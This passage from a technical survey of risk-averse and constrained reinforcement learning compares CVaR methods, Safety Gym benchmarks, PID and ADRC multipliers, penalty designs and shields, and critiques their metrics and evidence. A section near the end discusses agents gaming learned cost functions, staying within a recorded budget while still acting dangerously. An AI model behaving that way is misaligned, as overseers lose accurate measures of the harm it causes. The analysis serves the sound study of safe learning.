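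Starting the standard agent from a policy trained to maximize average return fails for the same reason. With both parts, the agent trains on its successes and on the losses the guard can cause, and it learns the long route.

If the weights fully correct for the oversampling, the sampler should make the updates less noisy without making the agent more cautious on average. But Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5. The worst conditions can require weights below 1/5, so the limit leaves them overrepresented. This may partly explain why the agent stays away from the guard while α′ is still high, though this is an inference that the ablations don't test.

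### Driving and server allocation

In the second task, a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds, staying as close as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leader picks a random action, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake, so about 3.9% of episodes contain at least one. The agent sees the leader's position and speed with a delay of 0.7 seconds. The risk level is 1%.

The improved agent's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the other agents', and it avoided the rare crashes that the risk-neutral agent had. It also kept a safer distance than the risk-neutral agent and used the accelerator and brake less. The standard CVaR agent, which trained only on the worst 1% of episodes, fell much further behind the leader and had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, meaning that it performed worse in that 1%.

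In the third task, the agent runs between 3 and 10 servers in hour-long episodes and is penalized both for the servers it uses and for the time users wait. About once in 72 episodes, a sudden event doubles the rate of requests, which then gradually returns to normal. A new server takes two minutes to start, so users have to queue if the agent adds servers only after requests surge. The risk level is again 1%.

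| Agent | Usual number of servers | Average cost | 1% CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard CVaR | 8, at all times | about 160 | about 67 |
| Improved CVaR | 5, more when needed | 107 | 56 |

Costs here are relative to the risk-neutral agent's. The standard agent's values follow from the percentages that Greenberg and colleagues report, which are rounded.

The standard agent paid for 8 servers in every ordinary hour to lower the cost of the worst episodes by about a third. The improved agent lowered that cost by 44% and raised the average cost by only 7%. This is the clearest measurement of timidity in the three tasks, because the improved agent got better protection for far less money.

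In the driving and server tasks, removing either part of the remedy again made both the average and the CVaR worse. The sampler normally learns from the worst 20% of a batch, but in the server task it failed to find the difficult episodes when Greenberg and colleagues raised this to 30%. The confidence intervals on their training curves come from resampling episodes, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

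### Remedies that leave the environment alone

A designer can make guards more common in a simulator, but often can't control what happens in other settings. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR*, propose a method that doesn't need this control. They observe that many tasks require caution only in some states. A driver on an empty highway, for example, can drive the same way whether or not they are worried about accidents. Their agent therefore mixes two policies:

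π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s).

The agent mixes a risk-neutral policy πⁿ, trained to maximize the average return, with an adjustable policy π′. The weight w(s) sets how often it uses π′ in state s. The agent trains w and π′ with the standard CVaR gradient, and trains πⁿ on all episodes collected so far. The risk-neutral policy helps the agent reach high rewards early on, so fewer of its episodes end in the same low score.

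The experiment used a six-by-six maze with α = 10%. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +10, and one square on the short route adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. The standard CVaR agent learned nothing useful, and most of its updates were exactly zero. The mixture agent, which started with the optimal risk-neutral policy, learned the long route. The weight on π′ was high only near the start, where the two routes separate.

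In larger tasks, the agent also has to learn the risk-neutral part. Luo and colleagues found that training it first and then freezing it led to a suboptimal policy in a lunar lander simulation. They suggest that the frozen policy had been trained mostly on states along its own best path, so it performed poorly near the safer one. Their final method keeps training it alongside the rest.

In the lander task, landing on the right half of the ground adds noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the reward. The mixture agent landed on the left more often than a risk-neutral agent and had a comparable final return. Two distributional agents failed to learn a reasonable policy. One used the shortcut of choosing the action with the best CVaR afresh in every state, and the other used Lim and Malik's corrected rule, which tracks past rewards. These results are averages over ten training runs.

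Luo and colleagues also compared their method with that of Greenberg and colleagues in the driving task, with α = 5% and 80 episodes per update. Both methods beat the standard CVaR agent on average return and CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues' method, which uses the sampler, learned faster and ended slightly ahead, so control over the environment seems to help when it is available.

Luo and Delage, whose method adds a quantile term to the CVaR objective, ran a broader comparison in 2026. Yudong Luo is the lead author of both papers. They used much the same maze, again with α = 10%. They set α = 20% for the lander and for a third task, balancing a pendulum on a cart, in which the reward becomes noisy when the cart moves too far to the right. The table summarizes their learning curves, also averaged over ten runs.

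| Method | Maze | Lander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | Fails | Learns more slowly | Cautious, but learns slowly |
| Predictive CVaR gradient | Improves, then fails | Fails | High return, often in the noisy region |
| Return capping | High return, cautious in some runs | High return, less cautious | High return, often in the noisy region |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than standard | Faster than standard, slower than the rest |
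| Quantile gradient | High return, cautious | High return, nearly always lands left | High return, cautious |

Luo and Delage's own method was the only one to combine a high return with consistent caution in all three tasks. It also had the highest CVaR in the lander task, so its better average return didn't come with worse results in the tail. In the maze, some return capping runs didn't learn the safe route, even though Luo and Delage gave that method the true quantile of the best policy, which it would normally have to estimate.

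The comparison has some weaknesses. Every method updated its policy from batches of only 20 episodes, so in the maze the standard CVaR agent learned from just two episodes per update. Luo and Delage left out the method of Greenberg and colleagues because it needs control over the environment. They also say they don't know whether their quantile update converges to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point.

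In 2024, Luo and colleagues tested agents on two tasks in which simulated robots, one with two legs and one with four, earn rewards for moving away from the origin, and one direction leads into a noisy region. They reported that the standard CVaR agent failed because it always finished near the origin, while the mixture agent moved away from the noise. Luo and Delage later dropped both tasks. They observed that a policy can earn a high return by wandering near the origin, which makes it hard to say what risk-averse behavior would look like. A final position near the origin is therefore weak evidence that the standard agent failed on these tasks, which had been the mixture method's most ambitious tests.

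Kim and Min address blindness to success by randomizing the residual budget at the start of each training episode, which also varies the agent's caution. The program draws the budget from a normal distribution centred on its current best estimate, and the spread usually shrinks during training. The designer has to find the initial spread and the rate of shrinkage by experiment, much as with ordinary random exploration.

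Kim and Min report that their algorithm significantly improves both CVaR and the stability of learning. The predictive CVaR gradient in the table is an earlier method of theirs, from 2024. Both methods learn to predict whether an episode will end up in the tail. Luo and Delage suggest that the earlier one failed in the maze because a neural network has trouble learning this prediction from the rewards collected so far. The newer algorithm learns it differently and adds the exploration over budgets, so it may not fail for the same reason.

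### Hazards that the designers chose

In all of these tasks, the hazard's frequency exceeds the risk level α. The guard appears in 20% of episodes when α is 5%, and emergency brakes and surges in requests appear in about 3.9% and 1.4% of episodes when α is 1%. In the remaining tasks, every visit to the risky area has a random reward. Hazards this common will affect the CVaR of a reckless policy. None of the experiments includes a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 episodes, which a 5% CVaR would mostly average out. An agent in the Guarded Maze would have encountered such an event only about ten times in its 100,000 training episodes.

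The lander and pendulum tasks contain no real disasters. The noise is as likely to be a bonus as a loss, and landing on the right is physically no more dangerous than landing on the left. For normally distributed returns, the 20% CVaR is the average minus 1.4 standard deviations, so an agent averse to unpredictability of any kind would choose the same side. Landing on the left also doesn't lower the average return. These tasks can therefore show whether an agent learns to avoid a risk it has no reason to take, but not how much return it would give up to avoid a risk that raises the average. The Guarded Maze and the server task are more informative because caution lowers the average return in both.

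The researchers also knew where the randomness came from. The sampler in the Guarded Maze works because someone listed the guard's probability and charge among the things it could vary. It can't oversample a hazard that the simulator leaves out. An agent may also learn to exploit features that exist only in the simulator. In the deep hedging experiments by François and colleagues, for example, the speculating networks' profits depend on a price model that real prices may not follow.

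The tasks are also small. The driving agent receives five numbers describing its situation, the server agent receives nine, and Greenberg and colleagues needed only a few hours on eight processor cores for each task. An idle agent in a maze with two routes has clearly missed the better one, but the same behavior might look appropriately careful in a task with thousands of possible strategies and no known best policy.

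These tasks give the agent little opportunity for gaming. It can avoid the guard or risk the charge, but it can't swap the charge for one that is much larger but much rarer, as Armstrong and Brigo's trader does.

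## Benchmark studies of agents trained under a cost budget

Larger tasks have no known best policy, so researchers mostly compare agents with each other. Most of the comparisons below use Safety Gym or later suites with similar tasks.

### The eighteen Safety Gym tasks

Ray and colleagues created 18 constrained tasks by combining three simulated robots, three jobs and two densities of hazards. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and drive on a flat surface. Car has to coordinate two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. The three jobs are reaching a series of goals, pressing whichever button is highlighted, and pushing a box to a target.

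The robots have to avoid several kinds of hazard:

- marked areas on the floor, which don't obstruct the robot but count as dangerous;
- fragile vases and fixed pillars;
- moving objects called gremlins;
- in the button tasks, all the buttons that aren't highlighted.

The program rearranges everything at random at the start of each episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in which the robot does something unsafe adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, so an agent may do something unsafe in an average of 2.5% of its steps.

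Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard policy gradient methods that keep each update small, and both ignore the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier to penalize it. The fifth is CPO, without the learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues originally used as a safety margin. Ray and colleagues trained each agent for about 10,000 episodes with Point and Car and 100,000 with Doggo, using three random seeds. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, as percentages of the result for unconstrained PPO.

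| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the budget | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO | 109.4 | 113.2 | 100.4 |
| CPO | 78.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0 | 2.6 | 24.5 |

The multiplier methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost at least two-thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but stayed well over the budget, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the benchmark, notes that this overturned an earlier result by Achiam and colleagues, who had found CPO to be the better method.

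### Timidity or the price of safety?

A return of 24% could mean that the agent is timid or that the budget rules out most of what PPO was doing. The only way to tell is to compare the return with J*(d), the best return available within the budget, which nobody knows for the Safety Gym tasks.

The benchmark does provide a lower bound on J*(d), however, because no agent that stays within the budget can earn more than J*(d). If we treat both multiplier methods as compliant, PPO-Lagrangian earned at least 9 percentage points less than it could have, since TRPO-Lagrangian earned that much more with a smaller violation. With the Point robot the difference was about 22 points. Unconstrained TRPO also earned 44% more than PPO with the Point robot, so part of the difference may come from TRPO learning these tasks better rather than from PPO-Lagrangian being more cautious. The bound also can't show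 whether TRPO-Lagrangian is timid.

Breaking the averages down by difficulty and by robot gives some further clues:

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian return | CPO return | CPO cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hazards | 35.4 | 50.9 | 94.6 | 75.7 |
| Dense hazards | 12.6 | 15.3 | 62.1 | 42.8 |
| Point | 34.8 | 56.5 | 100.5 | 35.3 |
| Car | 37.3 | 37.4 | 79.4 | 36.1 |
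| Doggo | 0.0 | 5.4 | 55.2 | 106.5 |

The first two rows have the same budget of 25, which is harder to stay within when the hazards are dense. Some of the fall in return is probably unavoidable, because a robot surrounded by hazards has to take longer routes.

Doggo is the clearest case of timidity. PPO-Lagrangian kept none of the return, much like the idle policy. Ray and colleagues point out that ordinary PPO can make Doggo walk and that the multiplier methods can steer the simpler robots around hazards, so the agents failed to combine the two skills. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues trained Doggo agents that earned substantial returns while keeping close to a limit. They used budgets of 50 to 200 and a different neural network, so their results don't prove that a good policy exists at a budget of 25, but they make it more likely that the first Doggo agents failed to learn a task that was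 possible.

### How the scoring treats unused budget

Ray and colleagues calculate the violation score as

max(0, C − 25) / (C_PPO − 25),

where C is the agent's average cost per episode at the end of training and C_PPO is the cost of unconstrained PPO. An agent with a cost of 25 and an agent with a cost of 0 both score zero, so this number can't reveal that an agent has left its budget unused.

Clipping at zero also penalizes agents that aim for the budget exactly. Suppose PPO's cost is 125, and two runs of a constrained agent end with costs of 20 and 30. Their average cost equals the budget of 25, but their violation scores are 0% and 5%, which average 2.5%. The 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian could therefore reflect runs scattered around the budget rather than a general tendency to exceed it. A developer who wants a score of zero has to leave a margin below the budget, which reduces return. Ray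 and colleagues allow for this by accepting violations "within noise of zero", but someone still has to decide how much noise is acceptable.

The cost rate is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. A rate of 0.025 corresponds to the budget, but a lower rate always counts as better, even when the agent is already within budget. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that budgets make sense because reducing the cost beyond some point no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. Under their rules, TRPO-Lagrangian doesn't dominate PPO-Lagrangian because its cost rate was slightly higher, even though its return was 38% higher and its constraint violation was smaller.

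With the Point robot, CPO matched PPO's return and exceeded the cost budget by about a third as much. Any agent within the budget ranks above any agent over it, so an agent that never moved would still outrank CPO. That ranking is right if the budget is a real safety limit, but it is harder to defend for the budget of 25 that Ray and colleagues applied to every robot and task.

These scores are little help in identifying policies that are reckless in the way the bold policy is. Brushing against a vase costs as much as hitting a gremlin, and a robot already in a dangerous area can knock over a vase at no extra cost. The tasks have frequent, small violations and no rare disasters. An agent that keeps to the budget has learned to limit how often it touches hazards, which is useful, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would accept a 2% chance of a catastrophe.

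### PID control of the multiplier

The plain multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late and makes the cost swing around the budget. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three signals to which this type of controller responds. Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier to

λ = K_P (C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev),

or to zero if this is negative. I is the running total of C − d, which can't fall below zero, and C_prev is the cost at an earlier update. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the plain method.

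In the following example, the cost rises from 25 to 45 and falls back again, with d = 25, K_I = 1, K_P = 2 and K_D = 1:

| Cost | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | Plain λ | PID λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 45 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 35 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 25 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The plain multiplier peaks when the violation is already over. The PID multiplier peaks with the cost and then falls, so it is less likely to push the policy far below the budget.

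In the spring model of the multiplier, where each unit of cost adds 590 to the return and the policy learns at speed k, the proportional term damps the oscillation and eliminates it once K_P is at least 2√(K_I/k). The derivative term slows increases in cost by a factor of 1 + kK_D but has no effect when the cost is falling. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are zero when the cost is steady at the budget, and the multiplier must stay at 590 to keep it there.

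Stooke and colleagues tested this on four Safety Gym tasks, using a range of K_I values for each. For the plain method, a larger K_I reduced the oscillations but eventually reduced the return as well, because the multiplier jumped between its extremes and the agent could hardly learn from rewards. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation at moderate values of K_I and kept the return high. It also lowered the total excess cost over training in all four tasks, for every K_I below about 0.1. This measure counts only costs above the budget, so being more cautious than the budget requires lowers the cost rate but not the excess cost.

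The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the Doggo tasks. In two further tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the budget partway through training, from 10 to 35 in one and from 50 to 100 in the other. The derivative term made the cost approach its new limit more gradually. A slow approach would give a human supervisor time to intervene before an agent reaches its limit.

They also rescaled the cost part of each update to the same size as the reward part. Otherwise, multiplying every reward by 10 raises the correct multiplier from 590 to 5,900, and all the settings have to change with it. With rescaling, learning in the Point goal task was nearly identical for rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

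Stooke and colleagues present these comparisons as curves, not percentages. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for plain multipliers, PID multipliers and the paper's own method. The table shows the share of training episodes that exceeded the budget, with the average excess cost in brackets. All the agents used PPO, with five random seeds, and the reported figures imply a budget of 25.

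| Task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 90% (59.8) | 85% (45.3) | 50% (14.8) |
| Car, circle | 47% (15.9) | 53% (12.3) | 21% (7.7) |
| Racecar, goals | 81% (31.2) | 72% (27.1) | 47% (12.3) |
| Racecar, pushing | 58% (15.5) | 71% (28.2) | 47% (12.5) |

PID reduced the average excess in three of the four tasks but nearly doubled it in the fourth. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. The benefit is much less impressive than in the curves of Stooke and colleagues, perhaps because the three gains must be tuned to the task. Stooke and colleagues tuned theirs by hand, and Zhang and colleagues describe PID multipliers as highly sensitive to the gains.

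### A budget that moves

Zhang and colleagues use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering, to add two features to the PID multiplier.

The first is a temporary target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly to the real budget. If the initial cost is C₀ and isn't changing, the target after t updates is

r(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

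where c sets the speed. With d = 25, C₀ = 75 and c = 0.1, the target is about 62 after 10 updates, 45 after 20 and 27 after 50. The multiplier responds to the gap between the cost and this target, so it doesn't shoot up at the start of training. In effect the agent has permission to exceed the budget for a while.

The other feature is an observer, a small calculation that estimates how much of the movement in the cost comes from something other than the multiplier, such as random noise or the agent discovering a more rewarding but more dangerous behavior. The multiplier then offsets this estimate. The observer's speed adjusts automatically to how erratically the cost has been moving. The whole rule can be rewritten as a PID rule that follows the moving target and has linked gains.

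Zhang and colleagues prove that their observer estimates disturbances more accurately than the integral term does if the observer's speed is above a certain threshold. The proof applies to a simplified model of training in which the cost behaves like a mechanical system with bounded disturbances. In the Racecar goal task, between 54% and 65% of episodes exceeded the budget when either feature was removed, compared with 33% for the full method and 79% for PID in the same set of runs.

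The moving target could also make an agent timid, although this is an inference from the formula. Suppose an untrained robot barely moves and has a cost of 5, so the target starts at 5 and reaches only 10 after 10 updates. If the robot learns quickly and its cost rises to 20 by then, the multiplier responds to an excess of 10, even though the cost is still within the real budget of 25.

Tasks in which a robot earns rewards for running but has to respect a speed limit are a good test of this, because there the return and the cost conflict directly. These figures are averages over training:

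| Robot and base algorithm | Episodes over budget, PID → ADRC | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 40% → 17% | 23.9 → 17.4 | 1,366 → 1,156 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 39% → 0.9% | 24.4 → 12.0 | 1,448 → 1,081 |
| Swimmer, PPO | 28% → 7% | 23.6 → 18.3 | 32.5 → 29.1 |
| Swimmer, TRPO | 35% → 11% | 22.5 → 20.8 | 27.7 → 35.7 |

For Hopper with TRPO, ADRC almost eliminated episodes over the budget, but it lost a quarter of the return and left about half of the budget of 25 unused. The PID agent, with an average cost of 24.4, already met the stated constraint, which limits only the average. A policy that uses an average budget in full will often exceed it in individual episodes. Zhang and colleagues count those episodes as violations, so they score agents on a stricter requirement than the one in the training problem. ADRC's lower return is reasonable if every episode matters,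 but looks timid if only the average does. In the last row, ADRC improved both safety and return.

ADRC also needs tuning. In the Racecar goal task with PPO, lowering one gain from 1 to 0.01 reduced the share of episodes over the budget from 70% to 20%. In the Car pushing task, setting the same gain to 1 put 86% of episodes over the budget, compared with 67% for PID and 46% for the plain multiplier.

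The paper's tables also contradict each other. In the main comparison, the TRPO results for the Car pushing task match the appendix's numbers for the Car goal task. For two other base algorithms, the appendix swaps the results of the plain and PID multipliers. ADRC lowers costs in too many tasks for that general finding to depend on these rows, but its exact advantage over PID is uncertain.

### Credit that runs out

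A multiplier also gives the agent credit for being under the budget, at a constant rate of λ per unit. If λ is too high for a while, the agent can keep increasing its score by becoming more and more cautious. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proposes a penalty, called IP3O, that limits this credit. If x is the agent's estimated cost minus the budget, the penalty is

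- ηx when the agent is over the budget, and
- ηα(e^(x/α) − 1) when it is under the budget, which is negative and therefore a credit.

The constant η sets the strength of the penalty. Here α is a setting of the method, not a CVaR risk level. The most credit an agent can get is ηα. With α = 0.5, an agent half a unit below the budget already gets 63% of the maximum, and one two units below gets 98%. Reducing the cost from 23 to 0 would therefore earn almost no more credit.

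Penalties that apply only when the agent exceeds its budget also don't reward further caution within it, but their slope changes abruptly at the limit. The IP3O penalty has the same slope just inside and just outside the limit, which is meant to make training more stable there.

When η is larger than the correct multiplier, the best policy stops short of the budget, because just inside the boundary the penalty makes a small reduction in cost worth more than the return it gives up. The paper's theorem therefore isn't quite right in stating that the penalty doesn't change the solution of the original problem if η is at least as large as the correct multiplier. If each unit of cost always adds the same return λ*, the policy stops α ln(η/λ*) below the budget. With α = 0.5, that is 0.35 units when η is twice the correct multiplier and 1.15 units when it is ten times as large. These margins are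 small against a budget of 25, so the design limits excessive caution but doesn't eliminate it.

In the experiments, the budget was always 25 in the main comparisons, but α differed between suites:

| Suite | α | Outcome for IP3O |
|---|---|---|
| Running with a speed limit | 0.5 | Kept to the limit, with a better return than most rivals |
| Goal and button tasks | 0.1 | Often over the budget, but with much higher returns, especially in the goal tasks |
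| Circling and reaching tasks | 1.0 | Best compliance overall, with a slightly lower return |

Two rival methods got higher returns than IP3O with some of the running robots but broke the speed limit. In a separate test with two of these robots, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the return but led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 barely improved safety. α is therefore another setting that trades reckless behavior against timid behavior. The comparisons support the claim that IP3O balances the two better than older penalties, which lost return near the boundary. But they only compare methods with each other, and IP3O used a different α for each suite, so the results don't show how far its agents were from the best possible return.

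### Comparing finished agents

Zhang and colleagues also tested the final policies of seven methods in two running tasks and averaged the results over three seeds. In the table, RCPO and PDO are older multiplier methods. CUP improves the return first and then moves the policy back towards the budget, and IPO uses a logarithmic penalty.

| Method | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost | Hopper return | Hopper cost |
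|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 2,176 | 28.6 | 1,327 | 26.9 |
| IPO | 1,820 | 16.1 | 1,216 | 27.6 |
| PDO | 2,469 | 5.8 | 1,177 | 18.0 |
| RCPO | 2,297 | 15.0 | 1,555 | 37.5 |
| RCPO with ADRC | 1,642 | 10.2 | 1,249 | 9.3 |
| TRPO with ADRC | 2,394 | 14.6 | 1,471 | 10.7 |
| PPO with ADRC | 2,099 | 13.9 | 1,323 | 10.4 |

With a budget of 25, these figures give another lower bound on timidity. In the HalfCheetah task, adding ADRC to RCPO lowered the return by 29%, although RCPO was already within the budget. PDO earned about 830 more than RCPO with ADRC and had a lower cost, so that gap isn't due to the budget. In the Hopper task, RCPO was well over the budget, and adding ADRC brought it within the limit but lowered its return by 306. TRPO with ADRC earned 222 more at nearly the same cost, which suggests that most of the loss was avoidable.

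With only three seeds, some of these gaps could be due to chance. For example, the returns of the RCPO runs on HalfCheetah had a spread of 666. The ranking of the methods also changes between tasks. PDO had the highest return and lowest cost on HalfCheetah but the lowest return on Hopper.

Some tasks remain too hard for all of these methods. In the Car button task, agents built on DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that reuse old experience, went over the budget in about 99% of training episodes with every type of multiplier. Their average costs were between 76 and 89, more than three times the budget. ADRC with PPO had an average cost of 34 in the main comparison and 59 in a separate set of runs. In the Racecar button task, agents using ADRC with either PPO or TRPO went over the budget in at least 80% of episodes.

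At the other extreme, agents that controlled the four-legged Ant robot in the button task had average costs below 8 with every method. ADRC with PPO went over the budget in 0.01% of episodes, compared with 0.3% for PID. As with Doggo, low costs in a walking task are evidence of good control only when the robot also earns a good return, because a robot that hardly moves would also have a very low cost.

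There is less evidence about tight budgets. In Safety Gym, adding hazards without raising the budget cut TRPO-Lagrangian's share of the unconstrained return from 51% to 15%. The IP3O paper reports that agents learned to comply across a range of budgets in two easier tasks, Point and Car with goals. Neither experiment shows how much return the best policy could have achieved under the tighter budget.

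### Wrong cost estimates and gaming

An agent can also exceed its budget because its cost estimate is too low. Training makes this more likely because it favors policies that appear to combine high returns with low costs. Suppose a program considers 20 policies, each with a true cost of 30 and an estimate with a standard error of 5. Each policy then has about a 16% chance of appearing to cost 25 or less, and there is about a 97% chance that at least one does. If these policies have higher returns than the safe ones, the program will probably choose one of them. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes and reduces the 97% chance to about 37%.

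An agent's average cost over training can be within the budget even when its final policy exceeds it. On the Hopper task, RCPO agents had an average cost of 23.2 during training, which was within the budget, but their final policies had a cost of 37.5. For CUP on HalfCheetah, the cost rose from 16.3 to 28.6. The likely reason is that the robots ran slowly early in training and rarely broke the speed limit, and these low-cost episodes offset the high-cost ones at the end. Measuring the final policy's cost on new episodes would show whether it stays within the budget.

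Noise in the cost signal can also make agents timid, so that they leave part of the budget unused. Zhang and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise while training a Swimmer robot with ADRC. At a medium level, the average cost fell from 20.8 to 8.0 and the return fell by more than half. At the highest level, the cost was back to about 20 and the share of episodes over the budget had doubled, while the return fell further.

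Learning the cost function from data introduces a different kind of error. Ray and colleagues suggest learning it from people's judgements, to avoid listing every hazard by hand. A common approach is to show people pairs of episodes, ask which is worse, and assume that they pick the higher-cost one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference in cost. If an accident has a cost of 5 and the alternative has none, people would pick the accident as worse 99.3% of the time. If it has a cost of 50, they would almost always pick it, so a hundred comparisons can't reliably distinguish the two costs.

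The learned cost could therefore rank episodes correctly and still badly underestimate the worst ones. A policy with a 2% chance of an accident that costs 50 has an expected cost of 1. If the learned cost of the accident is 5, the policy's expected cost appears to be 0.1, which is within a budget of 0.5. Comparing severe accidents with mild ones would help, but the data would contain few severe accidents because they are rare.

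In all of these cases the agent may be following a wrong cost estimate. Detecting gaming, where the agent stays within the limit but still behaves dangerously, requires a different test. If the recorded cost in new episodes is over the budget, the estimate was wrong, and more data should help. If the recorded cost is within the budget but the behavior is still dangerous, the cost function is missing something, and more data of the same kind won't reveal it. An example would be a robot that knocks over vases only while it is already in a dangerous area. Benchmarks can't detect this because they score agents with the same cost function used in training.

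An agent trained for long enough against a learned cost function will tend to find cases where that function underestimates the real cost, whether or not anything in the agent represents the difference. Detecting this requires a separate measure of harm that the agent never trained on.

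## Shields: the guarantee, its assumptions and the experiments

A shield can prevent accidents from the first training episode, unlike a CVaR objective or a cost budget. But it relies on a model of what each action can lead to, and errors in that model can make the shield unsafe or far too cautious.

### How to build a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield before training starts. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The agent controls the valve and tries to save heating energy. The method has four steps:

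1. Write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, next or always. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.
2. Model the environment. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities or rewards, but it must include everything the real environment might do. For the tank, it covers water levels and flows and leaves out energy use.
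3. Treat the rule and the model as a game in which an opponent picks the worst outcome that the model allows. Compute the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the opponent does.
4. In each state, allow only the actions that are certain to keep the agent in the winning region.

Because the shield is computed from the game, it accounts for the later consequences of each action. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment but could fill the tank, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away before a closed valve can open again. The game for the tank has 602 states, and a computer produces the shield in less than a second.

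### Offering safe actions or overriding the agent

Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that act either before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works for a finished policy that nobody can retrain, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield.

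During training, however, overriding the agent makes it unclear what it should learn. Suppose a car's agent chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead. The program can penalize the choice to accelerate, or it can credit that choice with the reward for braking. If accelerating gets the credit, the agent has no reason to stop choosing it. A penalty discourages the choice but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

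The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. In a small grid world where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrected choices found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on a worse one.

### What the proofs cover

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one action available, as long as the model covers the environment's behavior. The guarantee holds throughout training and for any learning algorithm.

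They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action would leave a positive probability of breaking the rule, whatever the agent did afterwards. But this is weak protection against timidity, because a positive probability can be one in a billion. In the three-policy example, a shield that forbids accidents leaves only the idle policy, which still meets the theorem's definition of minimal interference. A coarser model makes the shield stricter, because the shield has to guard against everything the model allows.

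The safety proof doesn't cover events outside the model. In the game used to construct the shield, the agent wins if the environment does something that the model excludes. No later action can then lose the game, so the shield stops blocking actions. A burst pipe that drained the tank faster than the model allows could disable the shield just as the tank was running dry. A designer would need a separate response to such events, for example an emergency stop.

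A shield can't react to a hazard that the model doesn't represent. As with a learned cost function, training may steer the agent towards such hazards.

### Shields that allow some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, point out that complete safety is often impossible in a random environment. Their model includes the probability of each outcome. For each action, a model checker (a program that computes exact probabilities within a model) finds the lowest probability of an accident that the agent could still achieve after taking it. The shield compares this probability with a threshold.

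With an absolute threshold, the shield allows an action if its accident probability is at most δ. In the example, δ = 1% allows careful and idle but blocks bold, so the agent can learn the careful policy and earn 9.7 on average. If the model estimates careful's accident risk at 1.2%, only idle is left and the return falls to zero. Underestimating risk is dangerous, since the shield would allow bold if the model estimated its risk at 1%. Such errors are hard to avoid because estimating a 1% accident rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 episodes, about 99 of which end in an accident.

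An absolute threshold can also block every action in a dangerous state. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by allowing the safest action when none meets the threshold.

Jansen and colleagues mainly use a relative threshold. Their shield allows an action if k times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available, where k is a setting between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action is always allowed. But if the agent can idle without risk, the lowest risk is zero, so a shield with any k above zero blocks every action that carries a risk, and therefore blocks the careful policy.

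Neither kind of threshold limits the risk of a whole episode. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, which it may not do. If it takes a separate 1% risk at each of 100 decisions, every action meets a 1% threshold, but the chance of at least one accident is 63%. Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter calculation that assumes the worst later choices, but warn that it may restrict the agent too much. Like a budget that counts accidents, both kinds of threshold also treat small and large accidents alike.

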